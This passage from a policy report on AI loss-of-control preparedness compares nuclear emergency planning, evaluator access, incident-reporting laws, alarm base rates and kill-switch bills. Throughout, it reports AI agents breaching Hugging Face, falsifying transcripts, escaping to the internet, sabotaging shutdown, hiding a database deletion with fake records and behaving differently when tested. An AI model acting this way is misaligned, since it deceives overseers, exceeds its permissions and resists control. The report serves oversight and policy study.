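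This strengthens the case for requiring developers to prepare, since nobody else could have shut the agents down. It also gives less reason to trust that they have already prepared, because OpenAI let the test continue even though it had a safety framework, an on-call security team and monitoring that raised an alert.

### Whether governments could have acted in time

As far as the public record shows, no government had a chance to stop any of these incidents while it was happening. In the Medicare case, a duty to report immediately would have helped less than the public anger suggests. OpenAI could not have reported what it had not noticed, so the Australian government might still have waited up to 54 days instead of 83. For the government to hear sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents properly in June, and a reporting rule alone can't ensure that.

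Checks before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never intended to release that research model, so even if it had cooperated fully, it would have had no occasion to submit the model for the voluntary review in Trump's executive order. To find such dangers early, a government has to be able to ask about models that companies use only internally.

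Governments might do more good by combining signs that separate organisations can't interpret alone. By 16 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had recently taken over a server in its own network, and Hugging Face knew that unidentified AI agents had attacked it. An office that had received both reports might have asked OpenAI whether those agents were its own, four days before the company found the answer. The office would have needed staff who read such reports on the day they arrived. Services Australia did not read OpenAI's email on the day it arrived.

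## Dividing the work between operators and the state

Some tasks need the access and speed that developers have, and others need the legal power and public authority that governments have. A third position is therefore to divide the tasks between them, instead of making one of them responsible for all preparation.

For this division to work, operators and the state must each be able to do their part without waiting long for the other, and somebody must check that every task is assigned. Industries that handle dangerous materials have dealt with this problem for decades, and the American nuclear industry has some of the most detailed rules.

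### What Three Mile Island exposed

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the emergency response went badly. The operator took about three hours to alert the state's emergency agency. Two days later, federal officials misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation that proved unnecessary. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left. The surrounding counties had planned to evacuate people within about five miles of the plant, and now had to plan within days for an evacuation out to 20 miles.

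The operator had the instruments and the state had the police, roads and shelters, but the plant's licence did not depend on whether the two could work together. In December 1979 the president put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of state and local planning for nuclear accidents, according to *44 CFR Part 350* in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations. The following year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring operators of both new and already running plants to submit state and local emergency plans along with their own.

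### Two plans and two judges

The current rule, in eCFR's *Emergency plans*, sets 16 standards. The operator writes the on-site plan, which must assign duties for each shift, ensure the plant has enough staff at all times, and grade emergencies on a standard scale based on the plant's condition and any release. State and local authorities write the off-site plans, which cover evacuation, shelter and medical care.

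The operator must notify the authorities, whose plans must rely on the operator's information in choosing the minimum first measures. A county therefore doesn't have to repeat the operator's measurements before telling people to stay indoors. Residents must also learn beforehand how a warning will reach them and what to do first.

The authorities plan largely by distance from the plant. Within about 10 miles, the main concern is the radioactive plume, so people may have to leave or take shelter. Within about 50 miles, the concern is contaminated food. Planners adjust both zones for local conditions such as roads and population.

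Nuclear plant operators must rehearse with the NRC, FEMA and the off-site authorities at least once every two years, and must correct any faults the exercises reveal (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). FEMA judges the off-site plans and the NRC judges the on-site plan, both using their shared guidance, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (NRC and FEMA, 2019). The NRC then decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken. Without that finding, a new plant normally can't get an operating licence.

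This arrangement depends on the authorities being willing to plan, which a rule can't guarantee. In 1983 Suffolk County in New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant because it thought evacuating Long Island couldn't work. The NRC changed its rule in 1987 so that a local refusal would not automatically block a licence, but Shoreham never went into commercial operation. An operator can now write the off-site plan itself if it has tried in good faith to secure the authorities' help, and the NRC may presume that officials would follow that plan in a real emergency.

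The European Union divides the work in a similar way for chemical plants. Under Article 12 of its Seveso III Directive (2012), the operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances writes an internal emergency plan and gives the authorities the information they need to write an external one. The authorities have two years from receiving that information to finish the external plan. Both sides must review and test their plans at least every three years. The authorities can decide that a site needs no external plan, but they must give reasons.

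The nuclear and chemical rules show that operators and governments can divide emergency work without settling who leads on everything. They provide less evidence of how much damage this would prevent. No accident at an American nuclear plant since 1979 has seriously tested the off-site plans, so confidence in them comes mostly from exercises.

### Two lists of recommendations for AI

In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues assign work to both companies and governments. They ask developers for exercises and containment measures, and they ask developers and researchers to make their tests more reliable. They ask governments to agree with developers on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and to improve the tracking of computing resources. Developers, outside researchers and government AI institutes would work together on safety cases.

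Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, address all ten of their recommendations to the US government:

1. Interview employees of leading AI developers regularly.
2. Staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies.
3. Place auditors or resident inspectors inside the companies.
4. Set up an AI emergency unit.
5. Improve officials' expertise and awareness of the threats.
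6. Write plans for particular emergencies.
7. Hold regular drills.
8. Make sure that developers protect model weights.
9. Clarify which agency is responsible for what.
10. Coordinate with other countries.

Both lists include protecting model weights and international coordination, but they differ on how a government should learn of problems. RAND suggests considering compulsory reports from companies and protected channels for employees to raise concerns. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that officials interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. In their hypothetical loss-of-control scenario, a company uses AI to automate its own research, its leaders refuse the safety team's request to slow down, and worried employees don't know whom in government to contact.

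Interviews with staff could reveal things that a company's leaders don't know and so can't report, such as the agents' message board that some OpenAI staff had seen before the Hugging Face breach. An official who interviewed one of them in June might have heard about it, if that person thought it worth mentioning.

The lists also differ over who acts in an emergency. RAND makes developers responsible for preparing containment. Wasil and colleagues want the federal government to halt the dangerous system's development, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. That might be fast enough if a company's AI research were accelerating over weeks, but it would be too slow for agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face. Wasil and colleagues think the government might then nationalise the most advanced AI development, a far larger role than RAND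 recommends for it.

RAND mostly treats governments as a single party, so its recommendations don't settle which department would respond. Wasil and colleagues raise that problem but say little about what companies should prepare. The problem was still unresolved in 2025, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and authorities.

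### Who would do what

The nuclear division can be adapted to AI, with some changes:

| Task | For a nuclear plant | For advanced AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting trouble | Operator | Developer, with reports from hosting companies and victims | The developer has the model's records, but outsiders may notice the attack first |
| Stopping a model | Operator | Developer on its own computers; governments where others refuse to act | The developer can act in minutes, and a government can compel third parties |
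| Warning the public | State and local authorities, alerted by the operator | Government, alerted by the developer | The public needs instructions from a body that can also direct emergency services |
| Protecting infrastructure | State and local authorities | Utilities and hospitals, under government rules and with some public money | They know their own equipment, but much of the benefit goes to others |
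| Verifying plans | NRC and FEMA | A public regulator, helped by independent evaluators | A company shouldn't be the judge of its own plan |
| Dealing with other states | National government | National government | Companies can't make binding agreements between states |

Infrastructure needs the longest preparation. For cases where people could not regain control, Gruetzemacher wants immediate investment to restrict an AI's "attack surface", the places where it could break in or do damage. An electricity company can do this without knowing which model might attack it. But it has to do the work before an emergency, whereas the developer's tasks continue during one.

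The table assigns detection mainly to the developer, so if the developer misses a failure, everyone else could respond late. The nuclear system has the same weakness, as the three-hour delay at Three Mile Island showed. Checking whether the operator can detect trouble is therefore as important as checking whether it can respond.

### How a government can check a company's plan

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They are government employees who answer to the commission, and Wasil and colleagues propose them as a model for auditors inside AI companies. So far, AI companies have chosen which outside evaluators to let in.

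Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving the access Amodei promised in September. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

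These terms apply only to METR for now. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen that access later.

Money is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about 20 times the budget of the US government's AI institute. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

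Nuclear regulation shows one way around this. Under the rules on eCFR, operators pay FEMA a fee to evaluate off-site emergency plans, but they can't hire a more lenient agency instead. AI developers could likewise pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors. Governments also wouldn't have to match the industry's budgets with taxpayers' money.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's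 own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to inspection.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

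These restrictions could keep assessors from learning what employees know. An employee might hesitate to tell an assessor that a manager had ignored a warning if the company would learn of the conversation. Even if the employee did speak up, Apollo couldn't publish the account unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

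Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper access. Tests just before a model's release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates of the breach support it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators' findings do not influence decisions about development. An NRC finding can keep a reactor from opening, but neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run.

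### Audits required by law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. Its heaviest duties, including the audits, apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the public will see redacted summaries, while the full reports will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. That agency also plans for accidents at the state's nuclear plants, so it already has experience preparing for emergencies that begin on a company's premises.

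The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, developers must regularly send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in this use. The requirement could have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but a summary would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the danger.

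New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit because AI has no equivalent of the NRC's 16 standards, but the Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including incident response and the security of model weights, though a company might still pass by following a weak plan.

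The penalties are small too. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The smallest company subject to the audits takes in $3 million in just over two days. Such a company may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

Courts offer another check, though usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He used the term far more loosely than Bengio and colleagues do. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator has seen.

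### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A reactor doesn't move, so planners can draw a 10-mile circle around it and find out who lives inside. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a base on Modal's computers, and planners could not have identified either company by drawing a circle around an OpenAI data centre. Planners could instead list the services that depend on a model and the systems it has permission to use. This would help if a hospital's own AI system failed, but a model that broke out of its permissions could attack a hospital that had never used AI. The off-site plan for AI would therefore have to cover the whole country, and for many services it would resemble an ordinary plan for a large cyberattack.

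Nuclear rules also let an operator load fuel and test a new reactor at up to 5% of its full power before anyone has approved the off-site plans. This is reasonable because a reactor is much less dangerous at low power. AI testing, however, may be riskier than ordinary use, since developers sometimes switch off safeguards for it. An AI rule that exempted testing in the same way would not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

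Copies cause a more serious problem because the on-site plan assumes that the operator still controls the plant, whereas a developer loses control of a model once a thief or the model itself has copied the weights elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues conclude that a government then has few options and may need the cooperation of everyone who has the weights, so they focus mostly on preventing theft. For this kind of emergency, the state's checks on a developer's security matter more than its checks on the off switch.

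With open-weight models, there may be nobody who could write the on-site plan. Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify these models with little oversight. A law could make the developer assess the danger before releasing the weights, or give emergency duties to the cloud companies that run large numbers of copies. Neither measure would cover someone running a modified copy on private machines. The government would have to prepare for that case without an operator's help, so it would need some of the technical skill that the table assigns to developers.

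The developer may also be in another country. Radiation and chemical spills cross borders too, and the Seveso directive requires EU members to inform neighbours whom an accident might affect. But a reactor's neighbours know where it is, while a government may not know that a foreign company is testing a model that could reach its computers. Chatham House proposes protocols that international organisations could use in a crisis without waiting for a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a United Nations office could develop procedures for incidents that cross borders.

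Such protocols could get a warning to the right ministry, but they would not give that ministry authority over a foreign developer. Australian politicians could question an OpenAI executive in Sydney after the Medicare breach, but they would have needed OpenAI's consent or the US government's help to place an inspector in the company's American offices.

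## Warning signs, thresholds and reporting duties

International protocols and on-site plans can't help until someone notices a problem. Early warning has five steps. People choose indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest control is weakening, and watch for them. When an indicator appears, someone confirms that the signal is genuine and reports it to a person with authority. That person acts once the situation meets a trigger, a condition fixed in advance for starting a planned response.

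The arrangement fails if any step fails. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff confirmed that agents were using a server as a message board, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about it, a problem that better detection alone would not have fixed.

### Seven indicators

US intelligence analysts developed this method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, apply it to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The paper draws on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. It distinguishes indicators, which are theoretical behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of a system behaving that way.

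They propose seven indicators but don't say who should watch for each, so the last column below lists those who would have the relevant records or experience.

| Indicator | Possible signs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: secretly pursuing goals its makers did not intend | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning, invented justifications | The developer, and evaluators who can read the reasoning |
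| Deception: creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user | The developer, evaluators, and users who can check the facts |
| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the user's susceptibility | Users and people close to them; the developer, if it reviews conversations |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, altered shutdown commands, attempts to copy itself | Whoever runs the computers |
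| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions | The developer, hosting companies and the owners of systems it enters |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal | Good results in training, harmful methods or failure in new settings | The company that deploys it, and evaluators |
| Drift: gradual loss of safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model, slow changes in its answers | The developer, and outsiders who repeat the same tests over time |

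Unauthorised resource acquisition is the warning sign outsiders are most likely to notice, because it leaves traces on their own computers, as it did at Hugging Face. Manipulation is harder to find. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research showing that even if only 2% of users are open to manipulation, a model can learn to target them and behave properly with everyone else. An evaluator posing as an ordinary user would miss this, but a relative of a targeted user might notice it.

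The evidence for these indicators varies in how much it reveals about control. In tests by the research group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in every model. These results bear directly on whether people can stop a system. But the think tank counts insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Companies should fix such code, but it is weak evidence of whether they are losing control. If the list includes ordinary faults like these, people will report indications constantly.

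### From indicators to triggers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At Level 1, indicators have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and people are suffering harm on a large scale.

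The upper levels may be too easy to reach. The coding agent that deleted a company's database also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The think tank classifies this one case as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore has three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, and lacks only the widespread incidents listed for Level 4, the second-highest level. It is unclear whether Level 4 requires all of these conditions. If it doesn't, a recoverable mishap at one company would put the whole world at Level 4.

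The scale also doesn't attach actions to its levels, so it doesn't yet supply triggers. Its creators take no position on which level applies now and leave practical measures to later publications. They warn that by Level 4 the systems concerned may already be widely used, which is a good reason to attach actions to the lower levels.

A usable trigger is a specific event. For example, a developer could decide that if an agent under test connects to the public internet, the engineer on call must suspend the run within 30 minutes and tell the head of security. Staff can check whether the agent connected without first agreeing on whether it was scheming.

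### Warning before release and in use

Before releasing a model, a developer can test its capabilities, such as whether it can break into a network, and its behaviour, such as whether it lets people shut it down. The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks depend mostly on capability. Testers can repeat these tests under controlled conditions, but will find only the problems they test for. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models including o3 and o4-mini took covert actions less often when they recognised that they were being evaluated.

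Monitoring has to start before release because testing can cause an incident, as it did at Hugging Face. It also has to continue afterwards. "Pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough," Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He wants lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful events so governments and the public can learn about the technology as it changes.

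Staff and outsiders can report things that the monitoring wasn't designed to catch. California has a secure online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the governor's Office of Emergency Services. By law, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. In the invented weekend incident, the technician who noticed odd activity at the hosting firm would count as a member of the public, so the office would not have to review the technician's report.

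### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous behaviour is presumably rare, and a rare danger makes even a good alarm unreliable. Suppose that one system-month in 10,000 is dangerous, where a system-month is one AI system running for one month. The alarm catches 90% of the dangerous months but also sounds in 1% of the safe ones. Over a million system-months:

- 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds in 90 of them.
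- 999,900 are safe, and the alarm sounds in 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. A company running 1,000 such systems would have about ten false alarms a month and a real one roughly every 11 months. Staff who have just investigated a hundred false alarms will find it hard to take the next one seriously.

Cutting false alarms from 1% of safe months to 0.1% would make about one alarm in 12 real. Catching more of the dangerous months would barely help. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, only one alarm in 101 would be real even if every dangerous month were caught.

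A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It then confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so roughly 45% of the alarms it confirms are real.

A second check is much less useful if it relies on the same activity logs as the first, because whatever causes an error in one may cause an error in the other. If the second check wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten instead of one in a hundred, only about one in 13 twice-confirmed alarms is real. A hosting company's network records would make a better second check than another look at the developer's logs, particularly if an AI system might have altered those logs.

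However, waiting for both checks to agree means missing 19 of the 100 dangerous months instead of 10. This is the argument for graduated responses, which start with cheap, reversible steps after the first alarm and leave expensive ones until the second. Suppose that pausing one agent for an hour costs $1,000, stopping all of a company's models for a day costs $100 million, and either step would prevent all the harm if the alarm were real. The table shows how large the harm must be to justify each response.

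| Response | After the first alarm | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent ($1,000) | $112,000 | About $2,200 |
| Stop all models ($100 million) | $11.2 billion | About $220 million |

On these numbers, a company should pause a single agent after almost any alarm that could signal serious damage, then save the agent's records and start the second check. It should stop everything on the first alarm alone only if it expects a disaster. But if the damage could be done before the second check is finished, the first response would have to be strong enough to prevent it.

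Tests before release can help staff interpret later alarms. Suppose the tests identify a group of especially capable systems for which one system-month in 100 is dangerous. Nearly half of the same alarm's warnings about this group would be real, which would justify a stronger first response. The real frequencies are unknown, so a company can't use these calculations to set its thresholds, but it can record how many alarms turn out to be false and adjust the thresholds.

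### Four sets of reporting duties

A developer's internal alarm reaches a government only if someone passes it on. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to report certain incidents since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

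- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

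A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

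New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* states that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if they aren't certain. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the list of incidents largely follows California's, and the limit is 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life.

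The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

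The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a national duty in the United States to report AI incidents. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced in the House of Representatives and referred to two committees on 23 July 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Stolen model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt.

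| | First report due | Recipient | What the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Pass reports to other officials and publish anonymised yearly summaries; the attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Make rules and publish yearly reports; the attorney general can seek fines |
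| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Demand information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A new under secretary of commerce; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | Order a new outside assessment of the largest developers; the commerce secretary could restrict a model in an emergency |

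The bill that sets the federal deadline would also stop states from imposing their own duties on incident reporting, audits and transparency about catastrophic AI risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one set of rules, and Californian officials would benefit from a faster deadline. But if the federal office proved weak, states could not respond by imposing stricter duties. Their attorneys general could still ask to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

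### Reporting and response

One objection to these laws is that telling a government about an emergency doesn't stop it. The agents were inside Hugging Face's public-facing systems for about two days, so a company could have met California's 15-day deadline, or even a 72-hour one, and still reported the attack after it was over.

The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified as a reportable incident under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but a lawyer could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would cover loss of control without injury, but its definitions don't explain the term. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet. If that counts as loss of control, the 72-hour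 reporting period would have begun then, well before the breach. If only the breach counts, the period would have begun in July, when OpenAI connected the breach to its agents.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery also have little effect on a developer that isn't looking for incidents. None of the four deadlines would have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to identify its agents as Hugging Face's attackers. They matter more when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it, as OpenAI did for at least 29 days before emailing the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

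Even a prompt report may reach an office with few ways to use it. The incident-reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets California's emergency office review reports and pass them to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but doesn't let it order a developer to act. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that SB 53 does not provide full public visibility. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* makes the first anonymised summary due on 1 January 2027. Another developer whose system has the same fault might therefore learn of it months later, without enough detail to recognise the fault in its own system.

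The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the commerce secretary restrict a dangerous model, but only if the catastrophic risk is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". This is right about emergency orders, but it somewhat understates what officials could do after a smaller incident. They could require a very large developer to undergo an extra independent assessment, which could look for the cause before a larger incident occurred.

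The objection is therefore a good reason to connect reports to responses, but reports should still be required. An early report can help even if the recipient has no power over the developer, because it may give another organisation information it lacks about the same event. An early report also fits a graduated response. California lets developers amend a report as they learn more, so they can send a short, uncertain report first and correct it later. The recipient should expect many of these to be false alarms and have someone ready to make a phone call the same day, which takes little effort even if most calls reveal no problem.

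### Employees who raise the alarm

A company's leaders may not know about a danger, or may prefer not to report it, so SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Large developers must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees who sue successfully can recover their lawyers' fees, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

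The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a message board full of agents' notes might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California Legislature analysis, although outside testers may see the same warning signs as employees.

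The act protects employees' disclosures to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with authority over the problem. The other gap is that this list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. California's older whistleblower law may protect someone who reports to that office, but it applies to suspected violations of law, and a dangerous AI experiment may be legal.

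The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no protection for employees, even though the bill would depend on developers to report their own failures.

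## Stopping a system that is out of control

If an alarm turns out to be real, somebody has to stop the system. The difficulty depends largely on earlier decisions about where the system works, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. The people who run it can also maintain a way to slow it or switch it off, and test that this method works.

### Limits set in advance

Stix and colleagues concentrate on limits outside the model because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies inside a model lead to loss of control. A company can restrict an agent's internet access without settling that question. They divide the outside factors into three:

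- Deployment context: the job a system does and the setting in which it does it.
- Affordances: the resources and opportunities that let it affect the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions: what it has authorisation to do with them.

For deployment context, a company asks whether the setting is high-stakes, such as power grids, the military or AI research itself. It then works out how a failure could spread to connected systems, including ones that don't use AI. For each affordance, the company asks whether the task requires it, considers everything the AI could do with it, and limits that through permissions. Permissions should be the minimum the task needs, a rule that computer-security specialists call least privilege. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions.

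In the invented weekend incident, the logistics company's agent needed delivery records to clear the backlog, but it had no need to connect to unfamiliar computers abroad. Blocking such connections would have made the password it found much less useful, though it would not have made the agent better behaved.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to consider everything an affordance makes possible. The agents got out through a server that OpenAI had let them use to install software. Someone who had asked what else the agents could do with the server might have found the gap. But nobody can be sure they have thought of every possibility, which is a reason to remove affordances a task doesn't need instead of trying to foresee every misuse.

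Limits also make a system less useful. An agent that must ask before every purchase saves less work than one with a company credit card. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access and more important jobs. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have or could acquire enough access and ability for a single misaligned goal or ordinary malfunction to cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not remove the danger of malfunctions. They therefore want emergency plans as well as limits, and an emergency plan needs a way to switch the system off.

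### The AI Kill Switch Act

US congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to make such a switch compulsory. They introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so at least this draft predates the disclosure.

Under the bill, companies would build and operate the controls, according to Anadolu Agency. The government could order companies to use the controls but could not operate them itself.

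The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so these thresholds might change.

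The revenue test could apply too late to new models if "such technology" means one particular model. A company would not meet the test until the year after that model had earned $500 million, when a newer one might already have replaced it. This problem disappears if the phrase means all the large models a company sells. The secretary could settle the meaning by rule.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. The secretary would have to take into account whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

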